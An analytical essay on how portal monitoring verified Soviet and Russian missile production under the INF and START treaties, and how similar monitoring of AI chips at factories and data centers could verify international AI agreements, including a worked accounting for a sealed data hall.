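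Before START, the United States estimated Soviet missile production from satellites and other remote sensors. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that these estimates were uncertain because the sensors could not watch a plant all the time, and the plants were so busy that it was hard to tell which vehicles carried controlled missiles. Monitors at the gate could count the missiles accurately.

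That count was one term in a larger sum. If F₀ is the number of mobile missiles that existed when the treaty took effect, P(t) the number that have since left the monitored plants, and R(t) the number destroyed or otherwise removed, the host should have

F(t) = F₀ + P(t) − R(t).

The inventory equation also applies here, to a whole country's missiles instead of one building. The portal measured only P(t). F₀ was the weak term because the United States did not know exactly how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before the treaty, and worried that some were hidden where monitoring at Votkinsk could not find them.

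START dealt with this partly through serial numbers. The two sides listed the number of every existing mobile missile, and the monitors recorded the number of each new one as it left the plant. Inspectors could check the missiles at a base against the list. A hidden missile would have no valid number, so bringing it to a declared base for deployment or maintenance risked exposure. The host also had to report movements between sites and destroy retired missiles by agreed procedures. The Congressional Research Service calls this "something of a 'cradle-to-grave' monitoring regime" but concedes it would not have stopped a determined effort to build and hide some extra missiles.

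American monitors began START work at two plants in January 1995, a month after the treaty took effect, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency. One plant was Votkinsk, where INF monitoring was still going on. The other was Pavlograd in Ukraine, which had assembled the rail-based SS-24 missile. The United States and Ukraine agreed to end monitoring at Pavlograd after less than five months.

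The United States had never deployed a mobile ICBM, so it again had no equivalent plant to offer. To persuade Moscow to accept the portals, it classified its Peacekeeper missile as mobile and designated a "final assembly area" at Thiokol's plant in Promontory, Utah. Russia's right to monitor that plant ended in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the missile.

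The monitors had much the same rights at the gate as under the INF Treaty. Annex 9 to the inspection protocol allowed them breakbeam sensors, which register a vehicle when it interrupts a beam, along with weight sensors and cameras. START did not allow X-ray imaging. This mattered less for counting missiles than it would have for verifying the INF ban, because a canister with a missile in it added one to the total whether or not monitors could see the second stage.

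The host had more say over who served as monitors than over who carried out short-notice inspections. Under the *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, it could reject a monitor simply for being "unacceptable", but an inspector only for a criminal indictment or conviction, or a previous expulsion. Each side could list up to 300 monitors, though DTRA kept no more than 30 at Votkinsk, typically for stays of 3, 6 or 18 weeks.

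### Why the portals closed

INF monitoring ended at Votkinsk and Magna on May 31, 2001, when the treaty's 13-year inspection period expired. The ban on the missiles continued, but neither side still had the right to inspect for them. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk for another eight and a half years under START alone.

The U.S. monitors left Votkinsk on December 4, 2009, the day before START expired. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) reported that Russia insisted on excluding such monitoring from the next treaty. The two governments had already signed an agreement on October 21 on how to close the monitoring site. A U.S. diplomatic cable, published as Scoop's *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009), contains the agreement.

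Russia had reason to object, because a new portal regime would in practice have applied only to Russia. As The Washington Times (2009) noted, Russia was still building long-range missiles while the United States was not, and Russian inspectors had left Utah more than eight years earlier. Washington also cared more about telemetry, the data that missiles broadcast during test flights, according to the Brookings Institution's *The End of START, the End Game of START's Follow-On*.

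New START, which took effect in February 2011, had no separate limit on mobile missiles or on spares. It still counted deployed mobile missiles toward its overall limits, so the United States needed to know how many Russia had. According to the Congressional Research Service, this had become easier. The Americans had been counting for 15 years and were much less worried about missiles hidden before START, which would by then have been old and probably poorly maintained. Production had also fallen from dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s to six or seven.

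In place of the portal, Russia had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a controlled missile left a plant. The two sides also extended the serial-number system to submarine missiles, silo missiles and heavy bombers. Critics objected that the United States would no longer have its own count of new missiles and could not confirm that the numbers on Russia's list were unique. Ellen Tauscher, the State Department official responsible for arms control, acknowledged that the United States would not have the same oversight of Votkinsk, but said the START record and the new measures together would provide "everything that we need".

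Both positions had merit. A host that supplies the list can give two missiles the same number, and inspectors will notice only if they find both. A monitor who reads the numbers at the factory gate prevents this for every missile that leaves through it. But by 2009 the Americans felt able to give up the portal, partly because of the count it had already produced.

### Cruise missiles and the lack of a choke point

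During the START talks the Soviet Union also wanted limits on sea-launched cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft and can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The United States refused, largely because it could not find an acceptable way to monitor them. The two sides settled for annual declarations, which were politically but not legally binding, and a ceiling of 880 deployed nuclear missiles with ranges over 600 kilometers.

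OTA's *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992) examined what inspectors could have done if there had been a treaty. It called the task far more difficult than monitoring long-range ballistic missiles or bombers. One problem it listed was "the absence of choke points", places that every missile has to pass. The missiles could go to many kinds of ships and submarines and be loaded at a dock or from smaller vessels, so watching one gate would have covered only a small part of the route.

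Size was also a poor guide to whether a missile was legal. The treaties OTA considered would have allowed conventional cruise missiles, and a nuclear version could look much the same from outside. A future missile might leave the factory with a conventional warhead and receive a nuclear one later. OTA thought a ban on convertible designs was probably necessary but "far from sufficient". It also looked at tags, seals, radiation detectors and special facilities where inspectors could check the missiles.

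OTA concluded that none of the monitoring systems it considered could detect secret stockpiles of nuclear cruise missiles or small secret deployments. The systems could, however, force a determined cheater to move the work to clandestine sites. This is useful because a secret site costs money and creates new chances of discovery. The benefit depends on how likely other methods are to find the site, and OTA believed that satellites and similar means had only limited ability to monitor production and storage of these missiles.

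Some scientists were more optimistic. *Dispelling myths about verification of sea-launched cruise missiles*, an article in *Science*, set out the usual objections: the nuclear missiles were small, came from ordinary-looking factories, went to sea on many kinds of vessels and looked like conventional ones. It argued that secret production and deployment would still "not be so straightforward" and proposed a total ban on the nuclear version. As with the output ban at Votkinsk, inspectors would not have to count missiles, but they would still have to recognize which ones were nuclear.

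### Warhead parts that fit under a coat

In the fall of 1996 the Department of Energy commissioned a study of how Russian inspectors might confirm that the United States was dismantling nuclear warheads. The dismantlement took place at Pantex, a Texas plant that also maintained warheads the United States was keeping. One option in the study was a portal around all or part of the dismantlement area. Of the missile-era literature, this study comes closest to the problem of monitoring a data hall, because both involve small, valuable objects moving through a busy building full of secrets.

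Portals usually spare the host more intrusive inspections, but the study found that this advantage depends on the size of the items being monitored. According to a chapter hosted by FAS, the missiles under INF and START fit only in a railcar or a very heavy truck, while some warhead components would fit in a glove compartment or "under a coat". A portal for such components would work only if inspectors could search every vehicle, package and pedestrian. The study concluded that doing this around the whole dismantlement area would be "extremely intrusive" and could expose information about the warheads in service.

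Its solution was to wall off part of the area and reserve that part for warheads under the treaty. The cost estimates assumed up to 11 workshops for mechanical disassembly, four reinforced cells for the most dangerous steps, and an X-ray bay. Temporary walls would block the connecting corridors, cameras or other remote sensors would monitor the walls, and traffic would pass through a new portal with its own loading dock.

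The procedure would have worked as follows:

1. Inspectors search the empty zone once, to make sure that nobody has hidden a stock of warhead components in it.
2. Warheads enter through the portal, and no intact warhead may leave.
3. Components leave through the portal, and none may enter.
4. Inspectors record what passes in each direction and compare the components with the warheads.

The first step, an initial search, sets the baseline to zero, so each component that later comes out must have come from a warhead that went in. Without this search, the host could keep the real warheads intact inside and send out old components instead. Searching pedestrians and vehicles at random would disrupt the plant less but, according to the study, would also give less confidence.

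The inspectors would also need to know what was in the containers. The least revealing version of the scheme measured only whether fissile material (the plutonium or uranium that a weapon needs) was present. With more access, inspectors could compare a warhead's radiation "fingerprint" with those of its components. The Department of Energy study ruled out X-raying the containers because the images would reveal too much about the design. The same worry had led the negotiators at Votkinsk to limit CargoScan to two narrow strips.

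A fingerprint also has to come from something the inspectors already trust. The study concluded that checks at Pantex alone could not prove that an arriving object was the type of warhead the host had declared, and that someone would have to follow it from military custody. A review of earlier work in the Department of Energy study cites a similar finding from a 1993 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the U.S. government. The report found that the most important step comes at the beginning, when a weapon "is first declared to be a weapon".

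The study compared four options, all of which included monitoring the storage area. In two of them, inspectors or sensors also followed each warhead to and from the workshop, a procedure called chain of custody. The first rating in each pair applies if the United States shares relatively little classified information, and the second applies if it also shares nuclear-weapon data.

| Option at Pantex | Confidence in dismantlement | Risk of leaking other secrets | Setup and first inspection | Annual cost |
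| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitored storage | low / moderate | low / low to moderate | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Storage plus portal | moderate / high | low to moderate / moderate | $12 million | $7.0 million |
| Storage plus chain of custody | moderate / moderate to high | moderate / moderate to high | $6.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Chain of custody plus observation of the work | moderate / high | high / high | $6.5 million | $2.5 million |

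Over ten years, the portal at Pantex would have cost the host about $82 million, compared with $31.5 million for either of the chain-of-custody options. These figures, described as rough planning figures in the appendix to the Department of Energy study, exclude inspection equipment. Most of the difference came from having inspectors there permanently, at $5.5 million a year.

If the two sides shared little information, the portal cost more than chain of custody but provided no more confidence. If they shared more, the portal was the only option that offered high confidence without a high risk of leaking other secrets. The study still rated it low on "negotiability", its estimate of how readily Russia would agree.

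Radiation detectors remain central to designs of this kind. *Portal Monitoring Considerations for Treaty Verification Applications* (2025), a technical report from Sandia National Laboratories and its partners, describes portals that can detect a radioactive item and track its direction. It also lists break-beams and weight sensors, both types of equipment that START allowed. AI accelerators don't give off such radiation, so inspectors at a data center would need another way to detect them.

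### The 9M729 and missiles made elsewhere

The INF Treaty ended partly because of a dispute over a missile that the Votkinsk portal was not designed to detect. In 2013–2014 the United States first declared that Russia was violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it. INF inspectors had left Votkinsk more than a decade earlier, and the United States had to rely on its own intelligence.

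The portal's closure does not explain why the violation went undetected. The INF right to monitor a plant applied only to the assembly of certain ballistic missiles, so it would not have covered a cruise missile factory even before 2001. The checks used at Votkinsk would not have helped much either. A missile the size of an American Tomahawk, about 6 meters long, could have left in a truck shorter than the 14-meter threshold, and inspectors had no right to open such trucks.

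Better evidence might not have settled the 9M729 dispute. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) compare it with two earlier disputes that the governments resolved. One was over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the United States detected in the early 1980s and the Soviet Union eventually admitted was a violation. The other arose under START in the 2000s, over a new Russian missile with several warheads. Podvig and Woolf argue that the outcome of such cases often depends more on politics than on technical questions, and above all on whether both sides still want arms control. The quick settlement of the CargoScan dispute fits that pattern.

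### Was the assurance worth the cost?

The case for the portals is strongest for the missiles they were built to monitor. For more than two decades, Americans at Votkinsk could see for themselves what left the main Soviet, and later Russian, plant for mobile missiles. The Congressional Research Service credits START's inspections in general with easing suspicion and teaching the two governments to work together on compliance problems. According to the Department of Energy study, written while the START portal was operating, the treaty's inspections had gone "remarkably well" given the history between the two countries.

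The case against permanent monitoring is that it took a lot of effort to learn about one factory. As a rough illustration, suppose a permanent team at Votkinsk cost $5.5 million a year, the figure for hosting one at Pantex. With Russia adding six or seven missiles a year, the United States would have been paying more than $800,000 for each missile it counted. The true figure could be quite different, but the cost per missile must have risen sharply as production fell, because the team had to watch the gate whether or not any missiles came out.

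The portals were never meant to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the INF Treaty, told the Senate in 1988 that the agreement gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not secretly deploy a militarily meaningful force. That standard suited Votkinsk because bypassing the portal on a large scale would have required another plant for these very large missiles, places to store them and crews to operate them, and American intelligence had a reasonable chance of noticing. Cheating with cruise missiles would have required hiding much less.

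## The idea is taken up for AI, 2023–2025

Researchers working on AI agreements began to study the methods of the American monitors at Votkinsk more than 13 years after the last of them had left. The problem was similar: two governments that distrust each other want to limit something, but neither will let the other walk freely around its most valuable sites. AI chips were the obvious thing to watch, because developers need thousands of them to train a leading model and only a few companies make them. The proposals differ mainly over whether to watch them at the data center, at the factory or from inside the chip.

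### Portals for factories, samples for data centers

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker reviewed how governments had verified nuclear agreements and asked which methods would carry over to AI. An appendix describes how an international body could keep track of all advanced AI chips. Every chip would have a unique identifier, and states would report where their chips were. Chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time.

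Baker proposed portal monitoring at chip factories (fabs) and perhaps at a few of their suppliers. Monitors would look for undeclared chips going out and undeclared chipmaking machines coming in. A fab resembles Votkinsk more than a data center does, because the main worry about a factory is what it ships. Instruments on the machines would also record the fab's output, so an operator who under-reported it would have to defeat the instruments as well as the portal monitoring.

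Data centers would get visits and cameras instead. Inspectors would pick chip identifiers at random from the site's declared list and ask to see the matching chips. They would also watch the exits during each visit, in effect running a portal for as long as the inspection lasted. An operator might say a missing chip had just shipped out, so Baker suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period.

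Sampling is cheap if the violation is large. Suppose a country has declared N chips and M of them are missing. To have a probability p of picking at least one missing chip, inspectors need to check about

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

chips. This is Baker's formula for a single round of checks. With a million chips declared and 10,000 missing, about 230 checks give a 90% chance of finding one. With only 100 missing, the number rises to about 23,000. Baker could accept this weakness because the estimate assumed that a serious violation would take at least 10,000 chips. A portal that checks every shipment doesn't have the same weakness, since its chance of catching a diverted chip does not depend on how many chips stay behind. That is the best reason to pay for one.

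Baker notes that New START dropped portal monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful, but doesn't mention that Russia insisted on ending it. That judgment was also about a plant that by then made very few missiles, so it is little evidence of whether monitoring would be worthwhile at a busy chip factory.

A year later, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) listed ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers, from satellite images to whistleblowers. For data-center inspections, it included the option of continuous monitoring, with inspectors present at all times to catch violations such as tampering with hardware. It cited START I as a precedent and suggested continuous monitoring for chip factories too. START I is only a partial precedent, because its monitors were on duty around the clock but at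 the gate, and an inspector looking for tampering has to be near the racks.

### A jointly monitored data center

Scher and Thiergart applied portal monitoring to data centers in a report dated November 2024 and released as a preprint in June 2025. Their table of verification mechanisms includes "perimeter and portal continuous monitoring", in which materials entering and leaving a data center, especially AI chips, pass through portals that the parties monitor jointly to prevent chip theft. They rate its feasibility as high, with less than two years of preparation, and think that existing fences and cameras are "likely to be sufficient if they can be jointly monitored".

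The estimate is plausible for equipment. Large data centers already have fences, guards and cameras, and the inspectors at Votkinsk started with patrols and tape measures. But companies design their security against outside thieves. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater may be the host government, with billions of dollars to spend, so "theft" has to include an operator quietly removing its own chips. A host that controls the cameras could show old footage, so under joint monitoring the inspectors would need their own cameras or a way to verify that the footage is genuine. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside the halls.

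Their entry on portals is short and does not discuss searching people. The Pantex study had found such searches unavoidable for components that fit under a coat, and a two-GPU circuit board is not much harder to carry. Searches could be a bigger obstacle than the fences and cameras, because staff would have to accept them every day.

Scher and Thiergart would combine the portal with a registry of chips, physical counts, and cameras on the chips inside the building. With all of these, inspectors could recount the chips after a mistake at the gate.

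### Why track chips and not buildings

In an appendix, Scher and Thiergart argue that an agreement should track chips from the factory onward rather than depend on finding data centers. Their main worry is distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. They say each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. A secret site of this size would not stand out. Splitting the run might raise its cost by, say, 30%, but a government determined to cheat could afford that.

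More efficient chips make hiding easier still. Scher and Thiergart cite performance per watt improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which would cut the power needed for the same work to about a quarter in three years. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given result.

Chips are also closer than data centers to what an agreement would regulate. According to a 2024 estimate cited in the paper, more than 80% of data-center power went to work other than AI. AI's share has probably grown since, but a rule covering data centers would still send inspectors to many sites with no AI chips, some of them running classified government networks. Chips are also easier to find when they are first made, because fewer than 20 fabs make the most advanced ones.

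If this argument is right, a data-center portal can show that chips stayed at a declared site after they arrived, but not that every chip went to a declared site in the first place. START's monitors had the same difficulty with mobile missiles built before the treaty. The gap is large for AI because millions of chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central system that had tracked them. They conclude that an agreement should monitor both chips and data centers but rely more on tracking chips. They think a focus on data centers may be enough when the other party is a company under domestic law rather than a hostile state.

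### Sixteen H100s, 14 days and broken chips

Scher was also the lead author of a full draft treaty, published in November 2025 by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those above 10²². The team acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

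Article V requires any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be in a facility that the host has declared to the coalition's technical body. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough network links, or work together on one task. Two ordinary eight-GPU H100 servers in a building are therefore at the limit, and a third would exceed it.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and run at half that speed in practice. Sixteen of them would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, reaching the supervised level of 10²² operations in about a week and the banned level of 10²⁴ in about two years. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Scher and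 colleagues consider the number a best guess and suggest that it might have to fall to eight.

States would have 120 days to find their clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, which would serve as the baseline inventory. The register would list the chips' type, quantity and location, with serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and states would update it at least every 90 days.

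A state that wants to move AI chips must give at least 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency the state may move the chips first, but it must report the move as soon as practicable, and the technical body then verifies what happened. The article sets no minimum quantity for these notices, so monitors could not let a box through just because it held only two accelerators. The threshold of 16 determines which sites need monitoring, whereas the 14-meter limit at Votkinsk let smaller vehicles leave unopened.

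Broken, surplus and retired chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Nobody may destroy them without supervision, or salvage or resell their parts without permission. Otherwise an operator could write off good accelerators as failures and send them out with the scrap. The rule would burden a busy hall, which would have to keep counting every failed board until someone had supervised its destruction.

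### The case for each place

Data centers deserve the most attention in the near term because they hold most of the existing chips. Scher and colleagues argue that this stock will still matter as production grows, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, which new production does not reduce. Monitoring at the data center also works with today's hardware. Neither side has to trust a security feature that the other side's engineers might have sabotaged, and monitors can keep watching a chip throughout its working life. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To reduce the number of gates to monitor, they would move small clusters into larger facilities, where the owners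 could keep using their chips remotely.

At the factory, monitors can record a chip before anyone can hide it, much as START's monitors recorded the serial numbers of new missiles. Article VI of the draft applies this to the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory next to an AI processor), and then to testing, packaging and server assembly. Monitoring would continue until the chips were in a declared facility. If monitors could not track a factory's output, production there would have to stop until they could.

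Few factories would need monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, that two or three plants probably support the manufacturing process behind most AI chips, and that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. China's growing chip industry would add some sites. But factory monitoring doesn't cover chips that have already been sold, and it loses its value if new chips can disappear on the way to a data center, so Article VI also depends on monitoring data centers.

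The draft's commentary cites the INF portals as a precedent for Article VI, but wrongly states that inspectors were not allowed inside the trucks. They could look inside any vehicle large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and at Votkinsk they climbed into railcars to measure canisters. The actual practice is a more useful precedent for AI, because monitors at a chip factory or a data center would have to open boxes.

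Location checks on the chip could make many of these gates unnecessary. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds or less proves the chip is no more than 600 kilometers away. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. Measurements from several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

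Checking chips' locations remotely would be far cheaper than posting people at gates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. It rates a software version as feasible in the near term, but says versions with strong protection against tampering still need research. Scher and Thiergart estimate that location checks would be ready in two to four years. Their main concern is that the host could extract a chip's secret key and use a small computer in the declared hall to answer for a chip that had been moved elsewhere.

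Even a location check that worked perfectly would be too coarse to tell a data hall from a warehouse across the street. It also requires the chip to be switched on and connected, so a missing response could mean a fault, storage or diversion. These limits might be acceptable under an agreement that only had to keep chips inside a country, but not under one that had to account for the contents of a particular building.

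A more ambitious version would require chips to have a license from an international regulator, valid for a limited time or amount of computing, and to stop working properly without a renewal. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors might then not need to know where the chips were. One route is to put existing chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a separate security processor. They estimate that developing these devices would take one to two years, and manufacturing and fitting them another year. Someone would still have to find each existing chip to fit the device, so for those chips the plan depends on the physical tracking it might later replace.

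The three approaches work better in sequence than as alternatives. Factory monitoring stops the number of untracked chips from growing, data-center monitoring covers the chips already in use, and secure chips could reduce the need for both once they make up most of the stock. The main risk is planning for secure chips while neglecting the other two approaches, because the host would then have several years to hide chips.

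### What the boundary reveals about computing

None of this shows what the chips are doing, which Article VII of the draft covers separately. In its commentary, Scher and colleagues describe the INF portals and write that similar perimeter monitoring of data centers could provide "some clues" about operations from power use, heat and network traffic. For reasonable assurance, they expect to need some combination of on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, features built into the chips and similar measures. Operators might also have to declare their workloads and let the technical body rerun some of them. If the body still could not tell whether a facility was complying, the chips there would have to be switched off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

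The phrase "some clues" seems about right. A power meter can show that a hall is running near full capacity, but the load could come from training a new model or serving an old one to customers. This limits what a portal can establish about computing, but a portal can still count hardware. The draft needs that count too, since nobody can supervise the use of chips that have left unseen.

Other researchers start with how operators use their chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification to establish which models, data and code an operator used: security features in chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. None of these layers is a portal. Baker and colleagues also want to verify that nobody has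 a hidden data center, largely through people and intelligence. Their choice makes sense for an agreement about dangerous models, but it leaves open how inspectors would notice a few racks leaving a declared site.

### Can physical monitoring be continuous?

Ansari classifies 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and rates physical inspection as deployable now. The entry on inspection says it is limited by scale, because inspections are labor-intensive and "cannot provide continuous monitoring". That is true almost by definition of the periodic or surprise visits the entry covers, but the Votkinsk record contradicts it as a general claim about people checking a site in person. Americans watched that plant's exit for more than 21 years, from July 1988 to December 2009, with no more than 30 people there at a time.

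The inspectors at Votkinsk were always present, but their checks were not always complete, as the missing X-ray scans showed. Such gaps would do more harm to an inventory than they did to the output ban.

Ansari's argument about labor is stronger. Thirty monitors at each of the roughly 500 data centers above 10 megawatts would come to 15,000 people. Hosting permanent inspectors at all of these sites would cost $2.75 billion a year, based on the Pantex study's annual figure of $5.5 million a site. Baker puts the IAEA's entire 2022 verification budget at about $150 million.

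Many of those 500 sites would not need a portal, and at the largest ones the cost would be small relative to the value of the chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a site with 100,000 of them holds around $3.1 billion worth of chips. If permanent monitoring cost $11 million a year, double the Pantex figure to allow for inflation, it would cost about 0.35% of the chips' value each year. At a site with 5,000 chips, it would cost 7%. Resident monitors are therefore affordable at a few very large data centers, while smaller ones would probably have to rely on cameras and Baker's random checks, or send their chips to a larger site.

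## A hardware account for a sealed AI hall with one loading dock

Suppose two governments station monitors at a hall with 300 GB300 NVL72 racks and one loading dock. Each rack has 72 accelerators, so the hall has 21,600, spread over 5,400 compute trays. The monitors work at the boundary and go inside only to count. They need to know how many accelerators should be in the hall on any given day, and to notice if a small number go missing. Sixteen is a useful benchmark for a small number because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let an unmonitored site hold up to 16 H100s, and a host that secretly removed more than 16 accelerators could build a cluster the treaty forbids.

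### Closing the other exits

The monitors begin by listing every opening in the walls, floor and roof, including air vents and the holes for pipes and cables. A compute tray is 44 centimeters wide but only 4.4 centimeters thick, so it would fit through a narrow slot, and a circuit board from inside it would fit through an even smaller one. The host has to cover any opening that a board could pass through with bars or mesh, which the monitors then seal and photograph. Ordinary doors can stay locked and sealed, except for one staff entrance. That entrance should be next to the dock so that the same monitors can watch both.

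Emergency exits are harder to secure because fire codes generally require them to open from the inside without a key. The host can fit each one with an alarm, a numbered seal that breaks when the door opens, and a camera that the monitors control. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone tampering with one appears on the other. They also describe a "laser curtain" from nuclear inspections, which combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement across an invisible boundary. A cheater would have to fool the cameras and the scanners at once to use an emergency exit undetected.

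None of this helps much in an evacuation, when alarms are sounding and everyone is leaving. If 30 people each carried out one board, they would remove 60 accelerators. The exits can lead to a fenced yard with its own search point, which would be enough for drills and false alarms. In a real fire nobody should have to wait for a search, so the agreement should require a recount after any evacuation if anyone left the yard without being searched.

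Construction traffic is easiest to handle if the builders finish before monitoring starts. If the host is adding a second hall next door, it can put up a solid temporary wall and treat the building site as outside the boundary, much as the Pantex study proposed. Crews working inside the sealed hall have to move their tools and debris through the dock. If builders cut a hole in the wall for a machine too big for the dock, the hole becomes a temporary portal, and monitors stay there until the builders close it.

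The first months are likely to be the busiest for repairs too. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, had a serious GPU error about every nine minutes during testing, before regular operation began, and about every 84 minutes afterwards. Staff replaced a lot of hardware during the testing. A new hall could therefore be sending out faulty parts at its highest rate while builders are still coming and going, which is a good reason to delay the baseline count until testing is over, or to plan a second count then.

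### Taking the baseline

Once the exits are under control, the monitors go in and list every accelerator. Each entry includes the serial numbers of the accelerator and its board, tray and rack, so that the monitors can track parts when technicians move them. If the operator keeps the recommended 2% of trays as spares, the shelves hold another 108 trays with 432 accelerators, which brings the total to 22,032. The monitors also search storerooms, workbenches and the space under the floor for hidden servers.

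Reading the labels on 5,400 installed trays takes 45 hours at 30 seconds a tray, so two teams could finish in three eight-hour shifts. They would also need to open some trays to confirm that the boards are inside, and to test whether the hardware is genuine.

Data-center operators often have most of this information already. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) analyzes installation, failure and removal records for individual GPUs at 14,344 locations, linked by serial number and position. The records needed cleaning before they could be used for research, because some installation and removal entries overlapped, so that one location appeared to hold two GPUs at once, and some GPUs had moved to other locations as replacements. Monitors should expect similar errors in an honest host's records and fix them before the baseline becomes binding.

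### Arrivals, repairs and scrap

A day before each delivery, the host declares the serial numbers of the accelerators in it. The monitors open the boxes at the dock, check the serial numbers against the declaration and add the accelerators to the list.

Arrivals matter because a host could exceed its limit by bringing in undeclared hardware, and because a false arrival can hide a real departure. If the host gets a crate of empty tray shells logged as 16 accelerators, it can take 16 real ones out by another route, and a simple count of trays will still match the records. The inspectors at Votkinsk did not have this problem, because nothing that entered the plant could make it legal for an SS-20 to leave.

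Every departing accelerator needs a declared destination, which could be a repair shop, another monitored site or a destruction facility. It comes off the hall's account at the dock, but the national account should list it as "in transit" until someone at the destination confirms its arrival. Repair shipments need particular care because a tray sent out for one failed accelerator may contain three that work, which makes it a convenient way to divert good chips. The supplier may also send back a different tray, in which case the log has to link the old serial numbers to the new ones.

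Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until someone certifies that it has been destroyed. The simplest way to comply is to put a shredder at the dock and let the monitors watch the chips being destroyed. The monitors must also check ordinary rubbish. A box that brought a tray in could carry one out, so the host should flatten all packaging before it leaves.

Here is how the account might look after a month with five new trays, four trays sent for repair, and two boards shredded:

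| Entry | Accelerators |
| --- | --- |
| Opening stock (21,600 installed, 432 spare) | 22,032 |
| Five new trays | +20 |
| Four trays sent for repair | −16 |
| Two boards shredded | −4 |
| Expected stock | 22,032 |
| Count inside the hall | 22,028 |
| Difference | −4 |

Twenty accelerators have left and 20 others have replaced them, so the expected total hasn't changed. Four are missing, and the monitors know which four because they have a list of individual items. They ask the host to show them the missing accelerators. A technician may have left the tray on a workbench. If nobody can find it, the monitors review the seal and camera records since the last count, and then report the loss to both governments.

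The random samples that Baker recommends would save little work with losses this small, so the monitors might as well count everything. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of four missing trays, they would need to check about 2,360 of the 5,400 positions. If two trays were missing, they would need to check about 3,690.

A host may refuse to let the monitors back in after the baseline, but random requests for hardware could partly replace a count. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the inspecting side pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. At a monitored hall, the host would only have to bring the tray to the dock. One request a day, for a different tray each time, would cover 365 trays in a year and have about a 24% chance of including at least one of four missing trays. Daily requests would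 therefore be weak protection against a small theft, though they would quickly expose the removal of whole racks.

### Why staff and bags need the same check

The 14-meter threshold at Votkinsk has no useful equivalent here. A threshold low enough to catch a circuit board would also catch backpacks, toolboxes and rubbish bins. If it were high enough to let staff walk out freely, a technician could remove 16 accelerators in eight working days by carrying out one board a day.

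The staff entrance therefore has to work like the dock in both directions, because a technician can carry boards in as well as out. Everyone passes through it, including managers, security guards and the monitors themselves, and so does every bag, tool cart and bin.

The host can make the searches bearable by reducing what people carry. Staff can leave their bags in lockers outside and use tools that stay in the hall. Waste can go out in clear sacks. A board is also easier to find than much of what security guards look for, because it contains a lot of metal and is too big for a pocket. A metal detector and a quick look inside any container should find most boards, as long as people don't arrive with other large metal objects. The monitors don't need to read documents or examine storage drives, which should ease the host's worry about secrets.

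### How many accelerators would leave

The more accelerators leave the hall legitimately, the easier it is to hide a theft among them. If the operator replaces 5–10% of its accelerators a year, 1,080 to 2,160 leave, or about three to six a day. A theft of sixteen accelerators would be 0.07% of the stock but 1.5% of a year's departures at the lower rate. If the monitors record 1.5% of those departures incorrectly, their errors would be as large as the theft they are trying to detect.

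The best published counts of replaced GPUs are much lower. Cui and colleagues report that staff at Delta replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.36% and 0.82% a year. Pooling the two gives 0.45% a year, the rate that Avellar and Grunewald use. In the example hall, that would mean 97 failed accelerators a year, or about two a week.

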